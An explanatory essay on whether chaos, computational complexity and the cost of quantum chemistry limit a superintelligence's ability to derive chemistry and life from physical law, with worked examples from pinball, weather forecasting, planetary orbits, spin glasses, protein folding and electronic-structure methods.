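Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can measure all 10²⁶ particles of a brain exactly, but for many purposes an approximate measurement is enough. A small error in the measured position of Halley's comet causes only a small error in the predicted date of its next return. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so an approximate measurement allows accurate prediction only for a limited time. The dispute is over how far a superintelligence with better instruments could extend that time, and whether there is a point beyond which no improvement would help.

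### The prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, which takes its name from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, measures how fast errors grow. Suppose two copies of a chaotic system start a tiny distance ε apart. After a time *t* they are about εe^(λ*t*) apart, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. A forecast fails when this distance reaches the largest error we can tolerate, δ. Setting εe^(λ*T*) equal to δ and solving for *T* gives the prediction horizon:

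*T* = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

The horizon depends on the logarithm of ε, so each tenfold reduction in ε through better measurement extends it by the same amount, 2.3/λ. In principle the horizon can keep growing steadily, but only if measurements improve exponentially. This is why Amodei remarked that even a very powerful AI could predict chaotic systems only slightly further ahead than today's computers. More intelligence can remove errors from the model and the calculation, but it cannot reduce ε without a better instrument.

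Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, adds that no reasoner can work out its own prediction horizon for every possible system, but only sketches a proof. Even if the proof is right, it shares a weakness with other arguments from the halting problem. It doesn't rule out finding the horizon for a particular system, and scientists routinely estimate λ for particular systems.

### Twelve bounces

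Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applied this to pinball. He simplified the game to a ball moving without friction on a flat board among three discs of radius *R* = 2 cm, with gaps of *L* = 5 cm between them.

- The ball's path would pass a distance *b* from the centre of a disc if the disc were not there. The ball hits the disc at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ.
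- A small error d*b* in the path changes the angle by dθ = d*b*/(*R* cos θ).
- The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so its direction turns by 2θ and the error in its direction is 2dθ.
- By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disc, the error in its position is at least 2*L*dθ. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least (2*L*/*R*)d*b*, or five times the original error.

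In 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disc or miss it. Measuring the starting position a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by ln(10⁶)/ln 5, or about 8.6 bounces.

Heninger says that the uncertainty principle rules out a precision finer than an atom's width. For something as heavy as a pinball, the quantum limit is about a million times smaller. This extends the prediction horizon from 12 bounces to about 21, which hardly affects his point.

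### Two weeks of weather

The best-known prediction horizon is the two-week limit on weather forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people usually credit the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Errors in today's models grow faster. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives doubling times of 33 to 37 hours for AI weather models, similar to those of conventional ones. At that rate, measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely would add about five days to a forecast.

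Lorenz's own argument, from 1969, was more pessimistic. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. In a standard theory of turbulence, the time an error takes to spread to eddies twice as large is multiplied by about 0.63 each time the eddy size halves. If an error takes one day to spread from eddies 200 km wide to eddies 400 km wide, it takes 0.63 days to spread from 100 km to 200 km and 0.40 days from 50 km to 100 km. However small the eddy in which it starts, the error reaches eddies 400 km wide within about 2.7 days. If the atmosphere works like this, better instruments could not extend the prediction horizon beyond a fixed limit. Meteorologists sometimes call this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary chaos.

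Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes. According to Vonich and Hakim, detailed simulations that include them put the limit of weather prediction at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

AI models trained on about 40 years of past weather have reopened the question. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that one of them, Pangu-Weather, does not show the butterfly effect, because smaller starting errors did not grow any faster. They have since found the same in AI models with quite different designs. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also miss the rapid early growth of tiny errors.

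This does not show that the real atmosphere lacks the effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models miss it because their training data leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather has four versions, which advance the weather by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. As the step gets shorter, tiny errors begin to grow as they do in physics-based simulations, but the forecasts get worse. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days.

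Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI trained on only the slow variables forecast them about seven times better than one trained on all the variables. They think the first AI learned the average effect of the fast variables without picking up their rapidly growing errors.

This result should encourage optimists, because it means a forecaster can do better by ignoring detail. An earlier estimate, based on searching old records for similar days, was that forecasting weather from past weather alone would require 10³⁰ years of data. But the AI forecasts in these tests still fail well before two weeks, so they provide little evidence about whether the ceiling exists.

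Vonich and Hakim tried to test the limit of weather prediction. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, to adjust the starting state until the forecast matched the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. They conclude that large weather patterns are probably predictable for at least a month, and that small-scale errors may have little effect on them.

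But they could make these adjustments only because they already knew what the weather had done, and some of the adjustments may have compensated for mistakes in GraphCast. When they gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), they kept the original starting states and adjusted GraphCast itself, and the forecasts improved by a similar amount. So a good match with later weather does not show that more accurate measurements would have produced it. They then accepted changes to the starting state only if they helped both models, and this reduced the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. This may be a good way to find the real errors in the measurements, but nobody yet knows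 how to find them in advance.

### The planets

The planets are much easier to predict than the weather, because they move through nearly empty space under laws that physicists know extremely well. Even so, the inner planets are chaotic. In *Is the Solar System stable?* (2012), the astronomer Jacques Laskar explains that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years, and to 150 million kilometres after 100 million years, or about 2% of the Earth's history. That error is as large as the Earth's distance from the Sun, so the forecast no longer contains any information about where the Earth is on its orbit.

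If errors grew at a constant rate however small they were, a millionfold improvement in measurement would have these effects:

| System | Time for an error to grow tenfold | Gain from measuring a million times better |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball | 1.4 bounces | 8.6 bounces |
| Weather | 4.8 days | 29 days |
| Inner planets | 10 million years | 60 million years |

The real gain from better measurements can be much smaller. Ceres and Vesta, the two most massive bodies in the asteroid belt, pass close to each other and to other asteroids, which makes their orbits far more chaotic than the planets'. They also pull slightly on the planets. The Observatoire de Paris reports that even if astronomers knew the positions of Ceres and Vesta to within 1.5 millimetres, their predictions would be completely wrong in less than 500,000 years, and the limit on calculating the shape of the Earth's orbit would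 remain at about 60 million years.

Observation can sometimes recover what calculation cannot. The shape of the Earth's orbit affects the climate, which leaves traces in layers of rock. In *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions*, Zeebe and Hernandez (2025) estimate that, without geological evidence, the orbit can be calculated reliably to about 50 million years into the past. Their own standard solution is reliable to about 58 million years because they could check it against the rocks. Someone reasoning from physical law alone would not have this evidence.

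### Does chaos limit what a superintelligence could do?

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence would be vastly better than people at almost everything. They argue that even a mind with unlimited computing power could never remove all uncertainty if it had to obey the laws of physics, because instruments have limited precision and no system is perfectly isolated. In a chaotic system, the remaining uncertainty soon becomes large. They conclude that some skills have a low ceiling, and that intelligence is much less useful where prediction fails. They think human behaviour may be partly unpredictable for this reason, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate.

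Critics reply that the limit on prediction does not limit what people can achieve. Heninger notes that expert pinball players avoid the part of the board he analysed. They repeatedly catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to the flipper, so they score highly without having to predict 12 bounces. The critics say most planning is like this, since people sail in storms and build houses that withstand them without knowing next month's weather.

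A planner can also correct errors before they grow. Suppose a fast robot could track the pinball and nudge it back to within 0.1 mm of its intended path after every bounce. The error would reach about 0.5 mm before each correction, and the robot could keep the ball between the discs indefinitely. The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict also lets a weak push have a large effect. However, the robot has to keep tracking and pushing the ball, and its task is harder if someone else pushes back.

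Critics also say that if planning required predicting chaotic systems, human beings could not plan either, yet they have travelled to the Moon. To show that a superintelligence would do little better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world, and Heninger and Johnson do not attempt this. Con artists manipulate people without predicting their exact thoughts, so chaos in the brain would offer limited protection against manipulation.

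These replies seem to me decisive about whether chaos would stop an AI from outsmarting people. But most of them do not help a reasoner trying to derive people from physics. That reasoner cannot avoid the chaotic parts of the Earth's history or nudge them back on course. It has to predict them or find questions whose answers do not depend on them.

### What chaos leaves predictable

Even when chaos makes a system's path unpredictable, the statistics of all its possible paths are often still predictable. We can't predict where a particular pinball will be after 20 bounces, but if we launched thousands of balls, we could calculate what fraction would still be between the discs. Similarly, nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a given day in July 2050, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the Earth's tilt and orbit determine the seasons.

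Laskar used this approach for the planets. He calculated 1,000 possible futures over five billion years, each with a slightly different starting state, and found about a 1% chance that Mercury's orbit would become very elongated. The orbits of the inner planets also followed simple statistical patterns. When he left general relativity out of the equations, Mercury's orbit became extremely elongated in more than half of the futures. No single path could be trusted, but the statistics depended strongly on the laws, which someone deriving a world from physics would have.

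Some slow patterns in a chaotic system can be predicted further ahead than its exact path, though not as far as its long-run statistics. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained an AI to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It beat the leading physics-based system on several measures when forecasting five to six weeks ahead.

But a model that gets the path wrong can also get the statistics wrong. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year and found that some produced impossible values, drifted away from a realistic climate or failed to reproduce the seasons.

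Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of chaos in which the statistics themselves are hard to predict. In a non-stationary system, the statistics change unpredictably over time. In a multistable system, they depend on how the system started. The Earth's climate appears to be multistable. Climate models suggest that with the same sunlight the planet could be either mild or covered in ice, and geologists have found evidence that it froze over, or nearly did, more than 600 million years ago.

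This is a serious problem for anyone trying to derive our planet. It is less serious for someone who only wants to know what planets with life are like, because they can average over many starting states. They could calculate how often planets of a certain size and distance from their star stay mild for billions of years. For that, they would need to know roughly how common each starting state is, but not the exact state of any planet. Deriving the Earth, however, would mean getting individual events right, such as the asteroid impact 66 million years ago that killed the large dinosaurs. The asteroid's path was chaotic, and a small change much earlier would have made it miss.

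Evolution may be harder to predict statistically than orbits. Living things change the conditions in which later ones evolve, as when microbes added oxygen to the air more than two billion years ago. If such changes can send life in many lasting directions, a statistical prediction must cover a very wide range of possible worlds, and human-like animals could be rare in all of them or common in a few.

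### How chaotic are brains and ecosystems?

Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or regularly. They do not know whether the brain amplifies atomic-scale disturbances until they affect behaviour, or whether some level in between damps them out. If every level amplifies these disturbances, they argue, a computer model of a brain might have to include individual proteins or even atoms, and copying a brain on an ordinary computer would be extremely difficult or impossible.

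The limit on prediction matters less if the aim is to produce a mind of the same kind. A copy of someone's brain that diverged from the original after a few seconds might have different thoughts, but it would still speak the same language and love the same people. Random numbers could replace the chaos unless the brain uses its details in a way that random numbers can't reproduce, and nobody has shown that it does.

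In 2010 Michael London and colleagues reported that one extra nerve impulse in a rat's cortex caused about 28 more in the cells that received it. They inferred that the cortex must rely mainly on average rates of firing, because the exact timing of impulses is too easily disturbed. To find out whether such tiny disturbances affect behaviour, researchers would have to make them while an animal is deciding something and see how often the decision changes. If it changes only when the animal is nearly undecided, most behaviour would be predictable without the microscopic details.

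Elisa Benincà and colleagues kept a food web from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank for more than six years. Although the conditions stayed constant, the numbers of each species rose and fell chaotically, and the researchers could predict them only 15 to 30 days ahead. But deriving life depends more on which kinds of organism persist than on how many there are of each. A better test would be to start many identical tanks and leave them for thousands of generations. If they all ended up with similar sorts of producers, grazers and predators, the general form of an ecosystem would be predictable even though its history is not.

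## Whether natural processes are too hard to compute

Chaos is a problem for a reasoner who knows the starting state only roughly, but even one who knew it exactly would still have to do the calculation. Computer scientists have proved that several questions about magnets, proteins and electrons are at least as hard as puzzles nobody knows how to solve efficiently. These theorems may seem to prove that no superintelligence could calculate chemistry from physics.

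### How theorists classify problems

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with their size. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

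A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no polynomial-time method for these problems exists. Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that the question was still open and that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes fellow complexity theorist Scott Aaronson as feeling in his bones that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

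QMA is the quantum version of NP. For a problem in QMA, the proof of a yes answer is a quantum state that a quantum computer can check in polynomial time with a small chance of error. QMA-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-hard ones, and most theorists expect that even quantum computers can't solve them in polynomial time.

P-complete problems are much easier, since they all belong to P. They are the problems in P that are hardest to speed up by dividing the work among many processors. If dividing the work could make the running time of even one of them grow no faster than some power of the number of digits in *n*, the same would be possible for every problem in P.

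### Three spins that cannot all disagree

A spin glass is a metal, such as copper, with a few magnetic atoms scattered through it. In the simplest model, each magnetic atom has a spin that points either up or down. The distance between two spins determines whether they have less energy when they point the same way or opposite ways.

In a system of three spins, each spin points up or down, and each pair that points the same way adds one unit of energy. If the first two spins are opposite, the third must match one of them, so no arrangement has zero energy. Of the eight arrangements, the two with all spins the same have three units and the other six have one. Physicists call this conflict, in which the pairs cannot all have their lowest energy at once, frustration.

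Listing every arrangement of three spins is easy. A hundred spins have 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 10³⁰, and flipping a spin to lower its energy with one neighbour may raise its energy with another. The ground state is the arrangement with the lowest possible energy.

However, there is a much faster way to find it than trying all 10³⁰ arrangements. Suppose the 100 spins form a block of 5 × 5 × 4, and each interacts only with its nearest neighbours. A program can sweep through the block from one end to the other, adding one spin at a time. For each arrangement of the 20 spins at the edge of the finished part, it records only the lowest energy possible for the spins behind them. That takes about a million records, updated 100 times, which a laptop can do in seconds. But a cube of 1,000 spins has 100 spins on each face, so the same method would need 10³⁰ records.

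Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the ground state of a grid of spins is NP-hard if the grid is three-dimensional, or if it is flat and in a magnetic field. For a flat grid without a field, he gave a polynomial-time method.

### Proteins, electrons and undecidable questions

The best-known results about proteins use the HP model, which reduces the 20 amino acids to two types, H (which avoids water) and P (which does not). The chain lies along the lines of a grid without passing through any point twice. Its energy falls by one unit for each pair of H's that are next to each other on the grid but not along the chain. The chain HPPH has five possible shapes on a square grid, not counting rotations and reflections, and only the U shape brings its two H's together. A chain of 100 amino acids has more than 10⁴¹ shapes.

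In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is NP-complete on a cubic grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and others proved the same for a square grid. But real proteins do not fold on grids, and Bahi, Bienia and colleagues (2013) add in *Is protein folding problem really a NP-complete one?* that the proof counts shapes a real chain could not fold into, and that many folding programs search a different set of shapes.

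In 2009, Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete proved that finding the ground-state energy of electrons is QMA-hard, using a model in which electrons hop between the points of a grid. They encoded the hard problem in a magnetic field that takes a different value at each point. Bryan O'Gorman and colleagues later removed the magnetic field but restricted the electrons to a fixed set of orbitals, the mathematical functions from which chemists construct electron states, and encoded the hard problem in the choice of orbitals. Chemists do not come across molecules with either of these features, so the theorems do not show how hard the problem is for ordinary molecules.

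Rule 110 is a cellular automaton that can imitate any computer. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting one of its cells after *t* steps is P-complete. Running the automaton gives the answer in about *t*² operations, so the problem is not hard in the way that spin glasses are. But even a vast number of processors probably could not find the answer in a time that grows only like the number of digits in *t*.

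Some questions in physics have no general method for answering them, however long a computer runs. The spectral gap of a material is the difference between its lowest energy and the next energy level. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf described a family of imaginary materials, each an infinite flat grid of quantum particles with the same interaction between all neighbours. Whether a material in this family has a gap depends on whether a certain computer program eventually stops. Turing proved that no method can determine whether every program stops, so no method can determine whether every material has a gap.

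The proof applies only to an infinite grid. A computer can calculate the gap of any finite piece in finite time, although the answer may stay the same as the piece grows and then change at some enormous size. Cristopher Moore's 1990 example, a single particle bouncing between fixed mirrors, has a similar weakness. The particle can carry out any computation, so no general method can tell whether it will ever reach a given region. But its position encodes the data in ever finer digits, and the uncertainty principle limits how many digits there are.

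### A hypothesis that AI may have refuted

An AI system has recently challenged one of the standard assumptions about hard problems. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some setting of *n* on-off switches obeys every rule in a list. Each rule gives positions for up to three switches, and at least one of those switches must be in the position given. For example, turning switch 4 off is enough to obey the rule "4 off, 7 on or 9 on". The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero.

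In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2 to the power *Cn* log log *n*/√(log *n*) steps, where *C* is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, which contradicts the hypothesis.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of the methods in OpenAI's preprint with three switches and two rules: switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, counting the solutions to each separately and multiplying gives the wrong total. The method therefore replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a blend, (1 − *T*) times switch 2 plus *T* times switch 3. At *T* = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into parts with three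 solutions and one solution, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total falls at a constant rate, by 2 as *T* goes from 0 to 1, so the true count, at *T* = 0, is 3 + 2 = 5. In a large puzzle, most of the work goes into finding these rates of change.

The evidence that the hypothesis is false looks strong. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and that two researchers soon posted simpler proofs. Fortnow had not verified the result himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind cautiously refer to "candidate refutations".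 *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) already treats the hypothesis as false.

The new algorithm has no practical use so far. Dias and Lima calculate that if its hidden constant *C* were 3, it would be guaranteed to beat trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches. It also does little for many other hard problems. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many switches. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds a similar obstacle for several problems whose solutions must be connected networks.

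None of the theorems about physics depends on the exponential time hypothesis. They rest on other assumptions:

| Problem | There is no efficient general method if |
|---|---|
| Spin glasses, lattice proteins | P ≠ NP |
| Electrons in the two models above | quantum computers cannot solve every problem in QMA |
| Rule 110, using many processors | some problems in P resist large parallel speed-ups |
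| Spectral gap of infinite materials | (no assumption needed) |

The hypothesis concerned how quickly the work must grow, and its failure changes very little for grids. The sweep through a cube of *N* spins already took about 2 to the power *N*^(2/3) steps. Bin Fu and Wei Wang published a method with a similar exponent for lattice proteins in 2004. Brunner and colleagues show that lower bounds of this kind still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older and weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990.

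### Why the theorems do not rule out a derivation

The theorems about spins, proteins and electrons concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some spin glasses or some chains of amino acids, but a fast method may still succeed on all those found in nature. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* goes too far when it describes an NP-complete problem as one where at least one case requires exponential time, because P ≠ NP is unproved and any single case has a fast program that just prints its answer. As Fortnow points out, P ≠ NP could be true while existing programs still work fine on the problems people care about.

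Hard cases can be rare. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes a 1991 finding that for many NP-complete problems, the hard cases cluster around a critical value of some quantity. For random 3-SAT puzzles, the quantity is the number of rules per switch and the critical value is about 4.26. Nearly every puzzle with far fewer rules per switch has a solution that is easy to find, and contradictions are easier to find when there are far more.

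The proteins in living things are not a random sample of possible amino acid sequences. *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* reports that only a small fraction of sequences fold reliably. Natural selection favours those that do, because a protein with no stable shape is usually useless. A theorem about how hard it is to compute folding for every possible sequence therefore doesn't establish how hard it is for the sequences in living things.

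A more general argument applies even if nobody has shown the natural cases to be easy. Seth Lloyd showed in 1996 that a quantum computer can simulate any system whose parts interact only a few at a time, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the system's size and the time simulated. If a molecule starts in a state that a laboratory could prepare and reaches its ground state within a second, simulating the molecule and its surroundings for that second would also produce the ground state. So if no polynomial-time quantum computation can find a ground state, the molecule will not reach it quickly either.

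Real materials seem not to reach their lowest-energy state in the hard cases. Window glass has a crystalline form with lower energy, but its atoms get stuck in a disordered arrangement as it cools. Spin glasses also get stuck, and experimenters can watch their magnetism drift for hours without settling.

Soap films are a more contested example. The Steiner tree problem, which is NP-hard, is to connect *n* points with the shortest possible network, adding junctions where they help. The paper *P=NP* describes a way to solve it by putting pins between two glass plates and dipping them in soapy water. The film between the pins supposedly traces the shortest network for any number of pins, hence the title.

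But a soap film only has to reach a shape that no small change would shorten. If four pins stand at the corners of a 10 by 12 cm rectangle, the shortest network has two junctions joined by a segment parallel to the longer sides, and measures 29.3 cm. A network with that segment parallel to the shorter sides measures 30.8 cm, but it is also stable because any small movement of its junctions makes it longer. With many pins, there are a great many stable networks that are not the shortest. Aaronson tried the experiment for his 2005 survey, *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, and found that the film sometimes settled into one of these.

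I think a good answer to the claim that complexity theory rules out deriving chemistry is that a reasoner only has to work out what matter does, and physical processes do not reliably solve NP-hard problems.

### Where this argument stops

The simulation argument gives a polynomial bound on the number of steps, but only for a quantum computer. No one knows a polynomial-time method for simulating every quantum system on an ordinary computer, so a superintelligence without a large quantum computer would depend on approximations that may fail for some molecules. A polynomial number of steps can also be far too many. Following the Earth's atoms through four billion years would take an estimated 10⁸² operations, which is infeasible even though that number grows only in proportion to the number of atoms and the time.

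When a system reaches its ground state, a reasoner can look for the lowest energy and ignore how the system got there. This shortcut fails for glass, which never reaches its ground state. Its arrangement depends on how fast it cooled and what state it started in. To predict that arrangement, a reasoner does not have to solve the NP-hard problem of finding the ground state, but must follow the cooling or find statistical rules that cover many possible coolings.

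Someone designing a molecule is in a worse position, because nature may never have produced the molecule they need. There are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible proteins with 100 amino acids, and evolution has produced only a tiny fraction of them. Simulating what nature does cannot find the one that binds most tightly to a particular virus. A designer can use simulation to test a candidate, but must still choose which candidates to test.

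Accepting a nearly perfect answer does not always make a problem easier. In the version of 3-SAT where each rule mentions three different switches, setting the switches at random satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that guaranteeing noticeably more than that is NP-hard, even for puzzles where some setting satisfies every rule. This is again a worst-case result, and designers often find molecules that are good enough. Evolution did not need the best possible molecules either, so someone deriving living things would have to work out which adequate ones arose.

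## What it costs to calculate chemistry from first principles

A reasoner who wants to derive people has to derive chemistry before reaching cells or evolution. Complexity theory neither rules this step out nor shows how to do it. Chemists have worked on it since Dirac's 1929 remark, with computers for most of that time. Their work shows how much computation the calculations take and how much they still depend on measurement.

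### The equation and its solution

Suppose the nuclei of a molecule stay at fixed positions. The Schrödinger equation for its electrons is then

*H*Ψ = *E*Ψ, with *H* = −½ Σᵢ ∇ᵢ² − Σᵢ,ₖ *Z*ₖ/|*r*ᵢ − *R*ₖ| + Σᵢ<ⱼ 1/|*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ|

The three parts of *H* stand for the electrons' energy of motion, their attraction to the nuclei (nucleus *k* has charge *Z*ₖ and position *R*ₖ), and the repulsion between each pair of electrons. *E* is the energy. The wavefunction Ψ gives a number for every arrangement of the electrons, and the square of that number gives the arrangement's probability. A chemist can apply the equation to water without any measurement of water, by entering the charges 8, 1 and 1 and looking for the lowest point on the energy surface, as in Born and Oppenheimer's method.

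Because of the repulsion, the behaviour of each electron depends on where all the others are, so Ψ does not split into separate pieces, each with an equation for one electron. A water molecule has ten electrons with three coordinates each, so its Ψ depends on 30 coordinates. A grid with only ten points per coordinate needs 10³⁰ numbers. At eight bytes each, they would fill eight billion billion one-terabyte drives, and the grid would still be too coarse to be useful. Walter Kohn called this the "exponential wall" in his *Nobel Lecture*. Laughlin and Pines based their limit of about ten particles on the same exponential growth.

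### Methods that never write out the wavefunction

Chemists get around this computational limit by using approximations. According to Physics Today's *Chemistry on the computer*, they typically build the wavefunction from a limited set of simple functions and simplify the way electrons interact. The main methods differ mostly in how they simplify those interactions.

In the Hartree–Fock method, each electron responds to the average position of the others, not to their individual movements. The method recovers 99.5% of a water molecule's total energy, which is about −48,000 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). But chemists want differences between energies, which are much smaller. Pulling water apart into three atoms takes about 233 kcal/mol, and Hartree–Fock gives about 162.

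Density functional theory replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in space. On the grid above, the density of water takes 1,000 numbers. The physicist Jones notes in a review that Dirac had recognised by 1930 that the density completely determines the state of an atom. Pierre Hohenberg and Kohn proved a general version in 1964, and Kohn and Lu Sham turned it into usable equations a year later. One term in those equations, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything that Hartree–Fock leaves out. Physics Today's *A half century of density functional theory* describes this term as formally exact but unknown. Chemists therefore use an approximate formula for it, called a functional.

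Coupled cluster methods start from the Hartree–Fock solution and add corrections for electrons moving into higher-energy states, one at a time, two at a time and so on. One version, CCSD(T), includes single and double moves and estimates the triple ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, report that chemists often call coupled cluster the gold standard for molecules in which one arrangement of the electrons dominates. MP2, a related method, needs less computation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Game changing quantum chemistry calculations push new boundaries of exascale Frontier* (2024) describes it as adding the interactions between pairs of electrons.

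In their standard forms, the work these methods need grows with the size of the molecule, *N*, roughly as follows:

| Method | Growth | Twice the size | Ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density functional theory | *N*³ | 8 times the work | 1,000 times |
| Hartree–Fock | *N*⁴ | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| MP2 | *N*⁵ | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| CCSD(T) | *N*⁷ | 128 times | 10 million times |

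If a calculation on a molecule takes an hour with either density functional theory or CCSD(T), a molecule four times as large takes 64 hours with density functional theory and almost two years with CCSD(T). In both methods the computing time grows polynomially rather than exponentially, but the results contain an error that nobody can calculate exactly in advance.

### Where measurements get in

Hartree–Fock, MP2 and CCSD(T) use no measurements of molecules. Whether density functional theory does depends on the functional. The popular functional B3LYP contains three numbers that the chemist Axel Becke fitted in 1993 to measured energies of small molecules. PBE, from 1996, contains no fitted numbers because its inventors chose the formula to satisfy conditions derived from theory.

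A strict first-principles calculation is therefore available, but a chemist still has to decide whether to trust it. Chemists usually choose a functional that has agreed with experiments on similar molecules, so measurements influence the result even when the formula contains no measured values. The choice can matter a great deal. Nitrogenase, the enzyme that gives living things most of their usable nitrogen, relies on a cluster called FeMoco, which contains seven iron atoms, one molybdenum atom, nine sulphur atoms and one carbon atom. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FeMoco's calculated energies as "exquisitely sensitive" to the choice of functional.

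A reasoner with no laboratory could replace the experiments with more accurate calculations, testing fast density functionals against coupled cluster on small molecules. This works as long as the functionals' errors on small molecules resemble their errors on large ones.

Choosing what to calculate is a harder problem. Zhai and colleagues took the positions of FeMoco's atoms from X-ray measurements of a crystal, and its electric charge and total spin from spectroscopy. They calculated the energy of a cluster that biochemists had already found. A reasoner starting from the laws of physics would have to pick this cluster out of all the ways to arrange a few dozen atoms, without knowing that an enzyme contains it.

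### Why small errors matter

The rate of a chemical reaction is proportional to e^(−*E*/*RT*), where *E* is the energy barrier that the molecules must cross, *T* the temperature and *R* a constant. At room temperature *RT* is about 0.59 kcal/mol, so an error in *E* of 0.59 × ln 10, or about 1.4 kcal/mol, changes the calculated rate tenfold. That error is about 0.003% of the total energy of a water molecule.

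Chemists call an error of about 1 kcal/mol "chemical accuracy". An error that small can still make the calculated reaction rate wrong by a factor of five, and an error of 5 kcal/mol makes it wrong by a factor of more than 4,000. In a living cell, thousands of reactions compete for the same ingredients, so an error of this size could make the calculation predict the wrong dominant reaction.

Errors in the calculated energies of similar molecules often cancel when the energies are compared. Lee and colleagues calculated the energy of forming alkanes, which are chains of carbon atoms with hydrogens attached, using a version of coupled cluster that ignores interactions between distant electrons. The amount of computation grew only in proportion to the length of the chain, and the error per carbon atom, compared with experiment, stayed constant. The total error therefore grows with the chain,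 but a reaction at one end leaves the other end almost unchanged, so most of the error cancels in the energy difference between reactants and products.

### Predictions that came before the measurement

For the smallest molecules, calculations have been accurate enough to reveal errors in experiments. In 1968 Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated the energy needed to pull a hydrogen molecule apart, and got a value about one part in 10,000 higher than the spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg had measured. Herzberg repeated the measurement and in 1970 reported a value that agreed with theirs. Herzberg had also concluded that methylene, a carbon atom with two hydrogens, was straight. Charles Bender and Henry Schaefer calculated in 1970 that it was bent at about 135 degrees, and experiments soon confirmed it.

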